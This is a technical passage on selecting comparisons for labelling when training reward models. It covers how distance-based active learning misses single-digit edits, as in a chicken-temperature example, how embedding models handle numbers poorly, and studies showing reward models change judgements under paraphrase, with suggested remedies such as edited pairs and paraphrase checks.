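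The two answers' features also have to differ, because a choice between almost identical answers, where φ is close to zero, reveals little. A choice between an accurate but curt answer and a friendly but vague one shows how people trade accuracy against warmth. People with different values will often disagree about such comparisons, so a team that selects them should plan on several labellers for each.

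### Where the method assumes smoothness

The engineering method assumes smoothness in three places. The distance weights treat a sub-model as unreliable near the data it didn't see, assuming that the other sub-models learned the right answer from that data. The distance term treats an input as nearly known if a labelled one is close to it. The convergence theorem requires a surrogate that passes through every observed output but never becomes arbitrarily steep.

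An abrupt change makes this last requirement impossible to meet. Suppose the true output is 0 on one side of a boundary and 2 on the other. If two runs on opposite sides are 0.01 apart, the surrogate needs a slope of 200 between them to match both. As more runs fill the space, the gap shrinks and the required slope grows without limit.

### One decisive digit

Suppose someone asks what internal temperature chicken must reach to be safe to eat. Response A correctly says 74°C and is clear and well organised. Response B gives the same temperature but is badly written, and a person has labelled A as the better response. The unlabelled pool contains a comparison between B and a copy of A that says 54°C instead. Almost everyone who knows about food safety would choose B in that comparison.

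If the embeddings have length 1 and the two versions of A have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. Since B is the same in both comparisons, this is also the distance between the comparisons. Such a high similarity is realistic. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences, identical apart from two extra words, had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

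Suppose four sub-models learned from the original comparison and give the wrong answer, 54°C, an 85% chance of being preferred. The fifth was trained without that comparison and is the only one to put the chance below half, at 45%. With equal weights, the variance is 0.026. With ρ = 0.3, and the nearest comparisons in the other four folds at a distance of 0.6, the fifth sub-model's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.08, which reduces the variance to 0.012.

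The distance term makes the method even less likely to query the edited comparison, even though the edit flips the correct label. With δ = 0.01, the edited comparison's total score is 0.012 + 0.002 = 0.014. An unrelated comparison with half the variance, at a distance of 1, would score 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.016 and go to a labeller first. If the original comparison were in the same batch, a rule against near-duplicates would remove the edited one.

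A linear final layer has trouble with such edits even when it scores the two versions of A against each other. If its weight vector has length 5, their scores can differ by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, so its preference for the correct version can be at most 73%. The same limit applies to every sub-model with a weight vector of that length, so their predictions can't spread far apart either.

Tests suggest that many embedding models handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave 5%. Across 13 models, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

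*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found that similarity depended more on the characters in the text than on the quantities. In the two models examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Both papers tested models built for searching and comparing text. A reward model trained to judge correctness may better separate answers that give different quantities, so a team should measure the distances in its own model.

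### How reward models react to rewording

Reward models can also change their judgement after edits that shouldn't affect which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of these edits to RewardBench comparisons, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. Leading reward models lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance under the more adversarial edits. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format.

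They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. For a response with human score s, the training penalty was

(R(original) − s)² + α × (R(original) − R(paraphrase))²,

where R is the model's score and α, set to 10, controls the importance of consistency. The table compares it with a model trained without the second term:

| Accuracy | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
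|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's score by 5 to 12 points. Consistency training improved results on altered text in every category except safety, but it lowered accuracy on the original text in all four. Part of that loss may come from removing shortcuts such as the boxed answers. The penalty might also make a model less sensitive to small changes that do matter, which this test doesn't measure.

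*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later found similar weaknesses by measuring how confident 26 reward models were in the better response before and after a change to the text. On chat comparisons, replacing important words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, and translating the responses reduced that of 22. The models were steadier on mathematics and code.

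*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had models watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction from 1 to 5. The robot's behaviour stayed the same while the instruction was reworded at least five times. When the rewording used synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave the same behaviour both a failing and a successful score in 15% of cases. This rose to 30% when the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. A four-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score robots contradicted itself in this way in 3% and 9% of cases respectively. Training on the task therefore seems to matter more than general ability, although newer general models might do better than GPT-5.1.

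This sensitivity offers an easy way to find errors. A team could paraphrase both responses in each unlabelled comparison and score them again. If the predicted winner changes but the meaning hasn't, the reward model must be wrong about at least one version. This works even when all the sub-models change their predictions together, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between them. The team would still need to test whether choosing comparisons to label this way works better than choosing them at random.

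### What could replace distance

With a linear final layer, the curvature matrix H measures novelty better than plain distance does, because the variance φ'H⁻¹φ depends on how much the training data have varied in each direction. A difference of length 0.2 in a direction with curvature 0.01 has a variance of 0.04/0.01 = 4, while a difference of length 1 in a direction with curvature 10 has a variance of 0.1. If few training comparisons depend on a single digit, a small change in that direction can still rank highly.

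This works only if the embedding records the change in a consistent direction. Opitz and Michail tested whether embeddings contain useful information about quantities that ordinary similarity doesn't show. They trained a linear model to weight each part of the embedding separately, but the share of distances ranked correctly rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. A linear final layer probably can't recover much that the embedding has lost, so a team may have to train more of the network.

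The team could also compare the gradients that the labels would produce, and choose a batch whose labels would change the weights in different ways. But each gradient depends on the label, which the team doesn't have yet. For the original chicken comparison, a model that gives response A an 85% chance has a gradient of (0.85 − 1)φ = −0.15φ. If the team uses the model's own guess as the label for the edited comparison, the gradient is almost the same, so the comparison looks like a duplicate. With the correct label, the gradient would be about 0.85φ, nearly six times as large and in the opposite direction. Trying both labels doesn't help, because a real duplicate would then look just as new. Gradients from earlier layers might separate the two answers if those layers represent the digit more clearly.

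Edited pairs address the problem most directly. Deng and colleagues used a language model to write two answers that differed only in a number, one meeting the condition in the question and the other failing it. They also reversed some questions, for example by changing "above" to "below". The way they built each example determined the correct answer, so nobody had to label it. A team could have a person check the 74°C answer once, then get three comparisons from that check by generating worse versions that say 54°C, 64°C and 47°C. For tone, refusals or other matters of judgement, people would still have to label the edited pairs.

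Paraphrases teach the reward model which changes to ignore, but someone has to check that they keep the original meaning. In a sample of 210 generated paraphrases, human annotators working with Jeung and colleagues flagged 25, about one in eight, as different in meaning. A panel of three language models caught 24 of those and rejected 17 others that people had accepted. This trade-off is good for training data, because discarding a valid paraphrase does little harm, while missing a change of meaning would teach the reward model to ignore a change that matters, such as a different digit.
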